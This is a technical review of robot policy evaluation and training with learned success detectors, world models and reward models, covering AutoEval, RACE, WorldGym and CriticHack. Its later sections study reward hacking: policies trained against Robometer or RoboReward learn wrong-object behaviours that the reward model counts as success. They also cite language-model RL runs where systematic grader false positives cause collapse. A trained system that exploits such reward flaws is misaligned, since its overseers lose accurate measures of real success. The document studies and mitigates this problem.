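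Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* when they reproduced an earlier method, VLAW. Over two rounds of training on real and imagined experience, their policy's success rate on a simulated task fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%. Some imagined rollouts contained distorted arms or grippers that disappeared. Others looked convincing but didn't match the actions. In one example from another task, the world model showed the robot lifting a cup and emptying it, while the same actions in the ordinary simulator left the cup where it was. The team suspects that world models trained on expert demonstrations tend to show success even when the actions are wrong.

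They therefore applied two filters. The first used the progress estimator Robo-Dopamine to score each imagined rollout, and passed only those that scored above 0.8. The score was the highest value in any sampled frame, so a rollout could pass even if the robot later undid its work. The second filter estimated the arm's movement from the generated video and compared the arm's rotation with the rotation the actions should have produced. It also measured how far from the expert's position the gripper closed.

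The team tested this procedure on a simulated task in which the robot empties a bin. They used two world models, their own WorldSync and the existing CtrlWorld. Each generated 3,000 rollouts per round.

| World model and round | Passed progress filter | Passed both filters | Share kept | Policy success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSync, round 1 | 1,114 | 553 | 18.4% | 57% |
| WorldSync, round 2 | 1,088 | 365 | 12.2% | 65% |
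| CtrlWorld, round 1 | 962 | 452 | 15.1% | 54% |
| CtrlWorld, round 2 | 909 | 323 | 10.8% | 57% |

Both policies started at 52%. Between half and two thirds of the rollouts that passed the progress filter failed the second filter, so a lab using the progress score alone would have kept many videos whose motion didn't fit the actions well. The share kept fell in the second round for both world models, even though the policies had improved. A generated rollout is cheaper than a real one, but a lab may need to produce five to ten for each one it keeps.

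A rollout that passes the filters might still have failed in reality. The policy's training samples came in equal parts from the imagined rollouts, successes in the ordinary simulator and expert demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the imagined rollouts.

The eight-point gap between the two final policies could also be due to chance, because each was tested only 100 times. Tests on four real-robot tasks are more convincing. With 25 trials per task, the policies succeeded in 59 of 100 trials before the additional training, 61 after training with CtrlWorld and 78 after training with WorldSync. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the quality of the world model mattered even after filtering. Chen and colleagues didn't compare filtered with unfiltered rollouts on these tasks, so the filters' contribution is unknown.

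## Can a learned detector pick the best checkpoint?

Training a policy may produce ten or twenty checkpoints, and the last one isn't always the best. The easiest way to choose is by validation error, the error in reproducing demonstrations held back from training. But in this test, the checkpoint makes each prediction from a recorded image. On a real robot, an early mistake changes the images the camera records next, and the policy may end up in scenes that no demonstration contains.

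Validation error was misleading in the AutoEval study, where Zhou and colleagues reported it for five policies. The policy with the lowest error, SuSIE-LL, failed all 250 of its human-scored trials, while the one with the highest, Open π0, succeeded in 126. Differences in model design may explain some of this. But *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) compared checkpoints from the same training runs in simulation, and those with lower squared error also did slightly worse on average.

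So a lab has to run the checkpoints, and telling similar ones apart takes many rollouts. If one checkpoint succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the worse one comes out ahead about one time in six when each gets 50 rollouts. A lab needs nearly 400 rollouts of each to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. At two and a half minutes per rollout, that is about 16 hours per checkpoint.

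### How AutoEval replaces the person

AutoEval runs a policy, scores the result, resets the scene and starts again. For each scene, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, into a detector in the way described earlier. In some scenes, the detector can also output "invalid", for example when an object is out of reach. They used a detector only if it was more than 95% accurate. Otherwise, they collected images it had misclassified and trained it again.

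For the reset policy, the team usually fine-tuned OpenVLA on 50 to 100 demonstrations, which included resets after failed attempts. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked. If it didn't, the system tries again, and it messages a person if several resets fail. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work. During a 24-hour test, one robot completed about 850 rollouts and needed help three times, which the team estimates took three minutes in total.

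Running a robot all day can also bias the comparison between checkpoints. When AutoEval tested the same policy nine times in a row, the policy's success rate fell after about eight hours because the motors had overheated. A checkpoint tested in the ninth hour would have looked worse for reasons unrelated to its training. AutoEval now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours, and alternating between checkpoints would reduce the bias further.

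In the main comparison, six policies each attempted each of five tasks 50 times. The table shows successes out of 50 on three of the tasks, as counted by AutoEval and by people.

| Policy | Open drawer: AutoEval / people | Close drawer: AutoEval / people | Fold cloth: AutoEval / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 40 / 40 | 46 / 46 | 13 / 12 |
| MiniVLA | 33 / 32 | 49 / 49 | 8 / 8 |
| Open π0 | 29 / 24 | 46 / 45 | 12 / 3 |
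| SuSIE | 1 / 2 | 18 / 13 | 9 / 10 |
| Octo | 1 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

On the other two tasks, moving a toy eggplant into a sink or a basket, the automatic and human counts were identical for all six policies. Independent sets of rollouts would be unlikely to match exactly, so the agreement may partly reflect shared rollouts.

The average Pearson correlation between AutoEval's success rates and the human ones was 0.942. This measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, so it can be high even if every rate is too high. The study also used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly one evaluation disturbs the order given by another:

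MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the two evaluations order i and j differently, otherwise 0]

N is the number of policies, and R is a policy's success rate as scored by people. Each policy contributes the largest gap in R between it and any policy that AutoEval ranked in the wrong order relative to it. For cloth folding, AutoEval ranked Open π0 above SuSIE and MiniVLA, although people scored it 14 points below SuSIE and 10 points below MiniVLA. The largest violations are 14 points for Open π0, 14 for SuSIE, 10 for MiniVLA and 0 for the other three policies, which average to an MMRV of 0.063. The average MMRV over all five tasks was 0.015, most of it from cloth folding.

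AutoEval correctly identified the best policy for every task. This is good evidence that a detector trained for one scene can replace a person when the candidates differ a lot. On the sink task, for example, Open π0 succeeded 47 times and the other five policies never did. Neighbouring checkpoints of one policy are usually much closer in performance. The most similar comparison available is the total over all five tasks, where people counted 127 successes for MiniVLA and 126 for Open π0. AutoEval counted 128 and 141, which gave Open π0 a five-point lead.

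The team also audited 50 trials in which Open π0 tried to put the eggplant in the sink. AutoEval wrongly recorded three as successes after the reset had failed, presumably because the eggplant was still in the sink from the previous trial. This can only happen after a successful trial, so such errors should raise the scores of good policies more than those of bad ones, exaggerating the better checkpoint's lead without changing the ranking.

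### From measured rate to true rate

Let p be a checkpoint's true success rate, t the detector's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The measured success rate is then:

m = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If t and f are known, solving for p corrects the estimate:

p = (m − f) / (t − f)

The next table applies the first formula to two invented checkpoints.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
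| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 30% |
| Successes accepted, as a share of all rollouts | 54% | 45% |
| Failures accepted, as a share of all rollouts | 2% | 15% |
| Measured success rate | 56% | 60% |

Checkpoint B is worse but gets the higher score. Correcting each score with that checkpoint's own error rates recovers the true success rates, 60% for A and 50% for B. But a lab that measured the detector once, on a mixture of rollouts from both, might use the average false-positive rate of 17.5% for each. The corrected rates would then be 53% for A and 59% for B, which still ranks B higher.

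The measured rate, m = f + p(t − f), rises linearly with p as long as the detector accepts successes more often than failures, so equal error rates preserve the ranking. If t and f differ between checkpoints, applying the same correction to all of them leaves any wrong ranking unchanged. Small differences may be harmless, since B overtakes A only when B's false-positive rate exceeds 22%.

A detector's error rates can differ between checkpoints because the checkpoints fail in different ways, as in the upper-drawer example. AutoEval's cloth results suggest such a difference. If the detector accepted all of Open π0's real successes and the two sets of trials had the same success rate, it must have accepted about 19% of that policy's failures. For MiniVLA, the counts matched exactly.

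Error rates that are equal across checkpoints still shrink the measured gap between them, multiplying it by t − f. With a true-positive rate (t) of 77% and a false-positive rate (f) of 23%, as in the earlier example for the best model on FailBench, a real gap of ten points appears as 5.4 points, and detecting it takes roughly three and a half times as many rollouts. A detector trained for the scene therefore seems the safer choice for comparing similar checkpoints, although Liang and colleagues conclude from RRM-Bench-1K that the strongest general models rank whole attempts well enough for selection.

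### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose ten checkpoints all succeed exactly half the time, and a perfect detector scores 50 rollouts of each. By chance, the scores will typically be about seven points above or below 50%. The highest of the ten will average about 61%, because it belongs to the checkpoint with the luckiest rollouts. With 500 rollouts each, the highest score would average about 53%.

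More rollouts don't remove the detector's errors. If the false-positive rates of these ten checkpoints had a standard deviation of ten points, their measured success rates would still have a standard deviation of five points after unlimited testing. On average, the top-scoring checkpoint would score about eight points more than a typical one, although all ten are equally good. The more checkpoints a lab compares, the more likely it is that one of them fails in a way that the detector counts as success.

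Running the winner again on fresh rollouts removes the luck but keeps the detector's errors. A small human-labelled sample can deal with both. The idea is to measure how far the detector is off on rollouts that a person has also scored, and subtract that from its score on the rest:

corrected rate = detector's rate on the large sample − (detector's rate − person's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the detector accepts 60% of 500 fresh rollouts of checkpoint B. A person and the detector both score another 100, and the detector accepts 60 while the person accepts 50. The detector's rate on those 100 is 10 points higher than the person's, so we subtract 10 points from the original 60% to get a corrected rate of 50%. This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which Kim and colleagues mention as a way to combine real trials with simulated ones.

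How much this saves depends on the detector. For checkpoint A, where the detector has a 5% false-positive rate, the corrected estimate's 95% margin is about 7 points either way, compared with nearly 10 points from the 100 human labels alone. For B, where the detector accepts 30% of failures, the margin is nearly 10 points with or without its 500 extra verdicts, so a lab might as well rely on the human labels.

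The labelled rollouts should be a random sample of the checkpoint's rollouts, including some that the detector rejected. If a person checks only the accepted ones, the lab learns how many were false positives but not how many successes the detector missed. Labelling rollouts from the runner-up also makes sense, since an error that inflated the winner's score may have put the better checkpoint in second place.

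### Judging rollouts inside a world model

A policy can also be evaluated without a robot or a human judge. The policy acts in video generated by a world model, as in the training experiments described earlier, and a VLM judges the rollout. The formula for the measured rate still applies, but the false-positive rate now includes attempts that succeed only in the video.

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, the first version of the WorldGym paper, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested this against the LIBERO simulator, where they knew the true success rates. They used GPT-4o to judge the world model's generated videos. They first evaluated OpenVLA, whose rollouts were part of the world model's training data, and then versions of OpenVLA with random noise added to the actions. The first row of the table averages their results over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

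| Policy | True success rate | Rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA, little noise | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA, more noise | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, most noise | 0% | 12% |

The paper concludes that the world model underrates familiar policies and overrates unfamiliar ones, but ranks them correctly. The ranking is correct among the three noisy versions, but across the whole table, a policy that almost always fails scores higher than the original. The estimates for the noisy policies have standard errors of about 15 points, so this reversal could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the inflation from 9% to 50%. GPT-4o rarely accepted failures when it judged ordinary recordings, so most of the inflation probably came from the world model. This matters for checkpoint selection because a new checkpoint may also act in ways the world model has never seen.

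Later results are often much better. The published *WorldGym* paper reports a high correlation with real success rates for several real-robot policies. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 as the judge and compared four types of policy on a two-armed robot. Over three tasks, the average correlation with real success was 0.942 and the MMRV was 0.044, compared with 0.411 and 0.261 for a conventional simulation. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, the largest comparison here, tested eight policies in 4,188 generated rollouts and found a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world results.

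These correlations depend heavily on how the video model works. WorldEval controls the video model with the policy's internal representation of its next actions. When Li and colleagues tried two other ways of encoding the actions, the correlation with real success became negative. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran the WorldGym test with Claude Opus 5.5 judging the output of five world models. When the models generated video quickly, in two sampling steps, the judge's scores placed Octo above OpenVLA for some models, the reverse of the real order, and kept the real order for others. The judge was the same for all five models, so the difference came from the video.

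Judges also make mistakes on generated video. *RoboWorld* (2026) found its VLM judge more lenient than people. In three examples, the judge gave scores of 5, 5 and 4 out of 5 although the scene had hardly changed. Fine-tuning on human scores may help. The judge in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) gave the same score as people for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. But the score combines task success with video quality, so the 88% doesn't show how often the judge counted a failure as a success.

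*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) measured how much less accurate a judge is on generated video than on real video. Its judge follows Robometer's design but predicts only success, because the team considered progress labels unreliable for recordings with detours and retries. It was 87% accurate on real videos and 79% on generated ones. The team attributes the eight-point gap to flaws in the generated video and considers it small enough for policy assessment. The gap varied a lot by task, from a 15-point loss for pulling out a plug to a 5-point gain for folding towels. With only 20 real episodes per task, some of this variation is probably chance.

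In the same study, the policy π0.5 attempted six tasks both on the real robot and in the world model, and the outcomes matched in 81% of episodes. This shows that the world model can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Because π0.5 was the only policy tested, the experiment doesn't show whether the world model can also distinguish a good checkpoint from a slightly worse one.

### Ranking checkpoints without rollouts

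Kim and colleagues' method, RACE, compares a checkpoint's predicted actions with those in a fixed set of successful recordings, and needs neither a detector nor new rollouts. Validation error uses the same comparison, but RACE counts the errors differently.

Average error treats every deviation as a loss, though a robot can approach a cup along many slightly different paths. RACE therefore sets a tolerance for each moment. It finds the most similar moments in the recordings, measures how much the actions there differ from one another, and takes a chosen quantile of those differences as the threshold η. If the checkpoint's prediction deviates by δ, the score for that moment is:

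w = exp(−max(δ/η − 1, 0))

A deviation within the threshold gets the full score of 1, and one twice as large as the threshold gets 0.37. The threshold is tighter where the recordings vary less, as in careful placement. RACE scores parts of the action, such as movement and rotation, separately, then combines the scores, giving more weight to the lowest.

The other change makes early mistakes lower the result more than late ones. After a serious mistake, the robot would no longer be in the situation that the recording shows next, so accurate predictions for the later frames mean little. RACE therefore multiplies together the scores up to each moment and averages these running products. Suppose a checkpoint scores 0.2 at one of a recording's five moments and 1 at the others. If the mistake comes at the second moment, the running products are 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average of 0.36.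 If it comes at the last moment, the average is 0.84. A plain average of the five scores would be 0.84 in both cases.

One experiment shows why this helps. Kim and colleagues disturbed a trained policy either slightly throughout a box-closing task or strongly at the moment the robot aligns the lid. Both disturbances changed the average squared error by about 2.5%. The slight one lowered success by 4 points and the RACE score by 1%, while the strong one lowered success by 40 points and the RACE score by 53%.

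The main simulation test covered eight tasks with ten training runs each. Every run produced 12 checkpoints, and the team measured how often each one succeeded in 200 rollouts. The table shows how well three methods ranked the checkpoints using ten held-out demonstrations.

| Method | Rank correlation with success | Best checkpoint ranked first | Best checkpoint in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 95% |
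| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 75% |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 0% | 20% |

Validation loss here means the same loss that the policy minimised in training. How well it ranked checkpoints varied widely between tasks, which its average correlation doesn't show. It ranked them almost perfectly for clearing up a drawer, where its correlation was 0.97 and RACE's was 0.64, but almost in reverse order for sorting cans. RACE was more consistent, which matters because a lab doesn't know in advance whether validation loss will work for its task.

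Kim and colleagues also ran 1,800 real-robot trials with two kinds of policy, using 30 rollouts per checkpoint. RACE again ranked the checkpoints better than the other methods. On one task, placing an apple in a bowl, its rank correlation was 0.83 but its MMRV was 0.23, so it misordered some checkpoints whose real success rates differed a lot. Adding successful rollouts from the final policy to the reference recordings reduced the MMRV to 0.07.

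These results use settings chosen for each task. In simulation, using the same settings for every task lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69, and a lab with a new task may get a correlation closer to 0.69. In the real-robot tests, the score leaves out the command that opens and closes the gripper. A checkpoint that moves correctly but lets go too early could therefore get a high score, while a success detector might detect the dropped object.

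RACE ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, and Kim and colleagues say the selected checkpoints still need real trials. RACE works well as a first step before a detector. In the simulation test, a lab that ran only RACE's top five of the 12 checkpoints would have missed the best one in about one training run out of 20.

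## What happens when false positives are trained into a policy?

A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns what many of its recordings have in common. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 50 failed attempts to open the middle drawer. If its errors are random, the 50 recordings might show slipped grips, missed handles and half-finished pulls, and no single wrong movement appears in many of them. But if the detector mostly accepts one kind of failure, all 50 might show the robot opening the upper drawer. The policy then gets 50 consistent examples of the wrong response to "open the middle drawer". As Bedi points out, the policy cannot detect that the behaviour it imitates ended badly.

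### One round of filtered behaviour cloning

In an invented example, a policy opens the right drawer in 20% of its rollouts, opens the wrong one in 10% and fails in some other way in 70%. A success detector accepts 90% of the successes, 90% of the wrong-drawer failures and 5% of the other failures.

| Outcome | Share of rollouts | Acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 rollouts | Share of accepted rollouts |
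|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 90% | 18 | 59% |
| Wrong-object failure | 10% | 90% | 9 | 30% |
| Other failure | 70% | 5% | 3.5 | 11% |

If the next policy reproduces the accepted mixture, its success rate and its rate of wrong-object failures both almost triple, with success reaching 59%. A lab that counts only successes would see a big improvement and miss that the robot now opens the wrong drawer in three out of ten attempts.

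The same calculation works for any outcome:

new share = old share × (acceptance rate of this outcome / average acceptance rate)

The average acceptance rate here is 30.5%, so any outcome that the detector accepts more often than that becomes more common. A wrong-object failure can therefore become more common even if the detector accepts it less often than a success. This is more likely when the policy is weak and most rollouts are obvious failures, because those failures keep the average acceptance rate low.

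Random errors would do less harm over repeated rounds of training. This detector accepts 12.5 of the 80 failures, a false-positive rate of about 16%. If it accepted 16% of every kind of failure, the next policy would still succeed 59% of the time, but wrong-object failures would fall from 10% to 5% of attempts. After a second round, the success rate would be 89%. With the systematic errors, it would be 66% after two rounds and could never exceed two thirds, because the detector accepts successes and wrong-object failures at the same rate, which keeps the ratio between them at two to one. The detector would classify 89% of that policy's attempts as successes.

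This model is idealised. A real policy doesn't reproduce its training mixture exactly, the original demonstrations usually stay in the training set, and copying a failed attempt can produce a different outcome. Real gains from filtered behaviour cloning are also much smaller than a tripling. The model is therefore better at predicting which outcomes become more common than by how much.

Experiments with language models support the distinction between random and systematic errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers and deliberately added errors to the grading. Random errors slowed learning but left final performance about the same. Systematic false positives, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word, made performance stall or collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, adds that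 the worst errors are those the policy can learn to trigger. For example, a robot can learn to open the upper drawer if the detector wrongly counts that as success, but it can't learn to trigger a false positive that depends on the afternoon light.

### Training a robot against a learned reward

The most detailed robot experiment is *CriticHack*, in which Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of filtering. They started with a diffusion policy, a network that takes several steps to turn random noise into a short sequence of actions. The policy had to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and didn't open the middle one far enough.

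In each training run, the policy made 5,040 attempts and learned to raise the score from a frozen reward model. The score was the predicted probability of success at the end of the attempt for Robometer and the expected grade for RoboReward. In the control runs, the simulator supplied the reward by measuring how far the middle drawer had opened. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

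| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Every row used the same task, starting policy and training algorithm, so the learned rewards caused the extra wrong-object failures. Both outcomes increased in all five runs with Robometer and in three further runs.

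Robometer's recommended recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On a set of recorded drawer attempts, the prediction exceeded this threshold in 73% of the real successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures, so the denser reward also failed to separate the two.

The team repeated the experiment with a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. They tested it on the same 512 scenes before and after each of five training runs. Ordinary failures became successes in 302 cases and wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, about as many as changed the other way. The new wrong-object failures therefore arose mostly because the robot had learned to open drawers and sometimes opened the wrong one, not because it had switched from the right drawer to the wrong one.

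The effect carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a matching cabinet, with 120 trials each for the starting policy, the Robometer policies and the simulator-reward policies. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's reward. The gap in wrong-object failures is unlikely to be chance, though its 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 percentage points. The small gap in success could easily be chance, so success rates alone would not have revealed the problem.

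### Why Robometer looked accurate

Before training, Robometer's AUROC on this policy's attempts was 0.850, meaning a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were ordinary ones, which Robometer recognised well:

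0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. An aggregate metric can therefore reveal very little about how a model scores a rare failure, and training a policy on the resulting false positives can make that failure common.

Robometer's scores depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction specified. When the team rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores dropped to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward also gave the middle-drawer videos slightly higher scores under this instruction. The informal review of errors in FailBench had found that models mostly detected when a robot handled the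 wrong object. The results may differ because drawers in one cabinet look alike and differ only in position.

### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the results with a standard model of reinforcement learning. The policy tries to score well without moving too far from its starting point:

maximise over π: E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here τ is an execution, r is its score, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets how heavily the KL term penalises a new policy π that departs from it. The probabilities of all executions must add up to 1. With that constraint, setting the derivative for each execution to zero gives:

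r(τ) − β log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) = constant

Solving for π gives the best policy:

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / E₀[exp(r/β)]

E₀ is an average over the starting policy's executions. This formula is called an exponential tilt. It makes each execution more or less likely according to its score but never creates a new one. Adding up all executions with the same outcome c gives the new share of that outcome:

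p(c) = p₀(c) × E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)]

This has the same form as the filtering formula, with exp(r/β) in place of acceptance. When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately:

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (mean score of c − mean score of all executions) / β]

An outcome therefore grows if its mean score is above the overall mean. On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so successes and wrong-object failures should both grow.

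The rule predicts direction better than size. For the Robometer runs, reweighting the starting policy's executions predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. But for a reward that multiplied Robometer's score by that of a task-specific success classifier, the predicted rise in success was 28 points and the measured rise was 16. These estimates also used the score increase achieved in training, so nobody could have made them in full beforehand. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which the reweighting leaves out.

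Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the means. The team saw this in a smaller experiment, where they froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In two runs with one training algorithm, wrong-object failures rose from 8 and 14 out of 64 attempts to 54 and 53, while successes fell from 12 and 10 to 4 in both runs. Anyone tracking the success rate would notice this collapse, but the earlier stage is harder to detect because the success rate is still rising.

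### Testing the rule on another task

In the second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks, rather than between the scores of decoy stacks and all executions.

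Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues used this to predict the results for three arrangements before training:

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, similar red decoy in second | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, similar red decoy in first | No rise | 18% | 0% |
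| Target in first position, red or blue decoy in second | No rise | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. With the simulator's reward, the policy stopped stacking the decoy in the first arrangement too, so the task itself wasn't the obstacle. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. So training with the same reward model can produce either the correct behavior or the mistake, depending on where the cubes are.

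These results led to a check that a lab can run before training. The lab runs the starting policy, has a person or simulator label the outcomes, and scores every execution with the reward model. It then compares the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the executions they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 labelled executions, whereas a single training run takes 5,040 attempts.

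The check was correct in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the team made the prediction before training. It also gave the correct direction on real video from the hardware trials, where Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all of that policy's trials. Overall accuracy was a poor substitute for the check. In the smaller drawer experiment, the later change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

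However, someone has to decide which executions to compare a failure with. In the second stacking arrangement, the decoy stacks averaged about 0.52, above the overall mean of 0.34 but below the 0.73 for correct stacks. The drawer version of the check would have predicted more decoy stacks after training, but training eliminated them. On a new task, the right comparison may not be obvious. The check also covers only failures that someone has labeled and that the starting policy already makes.

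### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues then removed the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, their software moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, re-rendered the video frames and gave them to Robometer. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames showed that drawer where it had started, with the arm still in its final position. This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes still averaged 0.61.

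With the new frames, training on the drawer task raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost exactly as training with the simulator's reward had. On the real robot, these policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the second rendering alone can't explain the improvement.

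Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Under this rule, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts would have been given no reward, because they also moved another drawer that far.

The repair needs a simulator that stores every object's position and a list of the objects named in the instruction. With that information, a lab could often write a direct test of success, and on the drawer task such a test worked equally well. The repair is more useful where success is hard to define in code but the relevant objects are known. It doesn't help when a robot handles the right object badly, for example by putting a bowl beside its plate. It also doesn't work directly on recordings from a real robot, because nobody can put the drawer back and film the same attempt again.

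### False positives during practice on a real robot

Before *CriticHack*, Liang and colleagues saw a similar problem with RoboReward when they compared it with their own model, Robometer. A real robot had to move a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to the table. They used reinforcement learning to steer an existing policy, π0, for about 40 minutes. The reward model scored the robot's progress and ended any attempt it classified as successful.

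During training, Robometer identified 18 successes and produced no false positives. RoboReward identified 6 successes but also accepted 45 failures, so only about one in eight of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. It often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot moved something other than the bowl. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

The second task shows more clearly how the errors shaped behaviour. The robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often counted this as a success, so the robot moved on to the second step. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate was still 20%, compared with 70% after training with Robometer.

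With 20 test trials per policy, the difference between 85% and 55% could be due to chance, but the difference between 70% and 20% is unlikely to be. Robometer's developers ran the comparison, and the two models also differ in how finely they score progress, so false positives may not explain the whole gap. The rise to 55% shows that a reward model can be useful despite many false positives, at least early in training. Robometer gave no false positives with the bowl but did with the drawers in *CriticHack*, so a false-positive rate measured on one task is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

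### How filtering differs from optimisation

Filtering and reinforcement learning both favour whatever the detector scores highly. In the idealised model, repeated filtering is even a form of exponential tilt. If the detector accepts outcome c at rate a(c) in every round, then after k rounds:

p_k(c) ∝ p₀(c) × a(c)^k = p₀(c) × exp(k log a(c))

The score is log a(c), and the number of rounds takes the place of 1/β, so each further round applies more pressure.

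A filter can only choose from existing recordings, but reinforcement learning also searches for behaviour that scores well, so it can find false positives that were absent at the start.

False positives matter less when filtering ordinary demonstrations, because most of them succeed. If 95% succeed and the detector accepts 90% of those, the share of failures would rise only from 5% to about 5.5% even if the detector accepted every failure.

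False negatives also affect filtered self-training and reinforcement learning differently. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a language model learned to write code from its own filtered solutions. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions made almost no difference, while false positives at a rate of one quarter lowered the success rate by 1.6 percentage points. The filter had plenty of correct solutions to choose from, but a robot lab with only a few successful rollouts may not be able to discard them so freely. In reinforcement learning, a false negative penalises a correct answer. When the checker wrongly rejected a quarter of the correct solutions, the model's own attempts passed 61% of the time instead of 70%.

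### What experiments on filtering have measured

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest robot experiment on filtering. A simulated arm had to stack a cube or put it in a tray. Its policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, such as where and how high to release the cube. In each round, the controller made 100 attempts, a VLM judged the final images, and the team fitted the settings to the accepted attempts.

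To isolate the effect of systematic errors, they ran a second version that accepted the same number of successes and the same number of failures from each batch as the judge did, but picked them at random. They tested eight combinations of judge, task and camera. In the worst combination, the robot left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of final attempts and succeeded in 75.8% with the judge's real verdicts, compared with 1.2% and 92.8% with the shuffled ones. The real verdicts led to clearly more of the tracked failures in four of the eight combinations, and the other four showed little or no clear difference. Later batches could differ between the two versions, so their overall error rates may not have stayed equal.

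In an earlier run, random errors at the judge's measured rates barely mattered. The controller reached 95% to 96% success, compared with 97% when the simulator supplied the labels. Systematic errors usually slowed the removal of a failure instead of making it more common. In six of the seven combinations where the judge had a known blind spot, the tracked failures still became less common than at the start. The filtering formula suggests that this happened because few failures could be accepted more often than the average attempt. On the tray task, the untrained controller already succeeded in about two thirds of attempts, so the average acceptance rate was probably high.

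Guan and colleagues also found that a detector's error rate can change even when the detector has no influence on training. When they selected attempts using the simulator's true labels, success averaged 97% over the training rounds, and the share of attempts that ended with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray floor fell from 15.9% to 1.8%. But the detector accepted 50% of the remaining failures of this kind, up from 31% without training, as more of them had the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera couldn't see the gap underneath. About half of the increase also appeared when the team refitted the controller to all its attempts, so selection was only part of the cause. The detector made fewer such errors per attempt than before because these failures had become rare.

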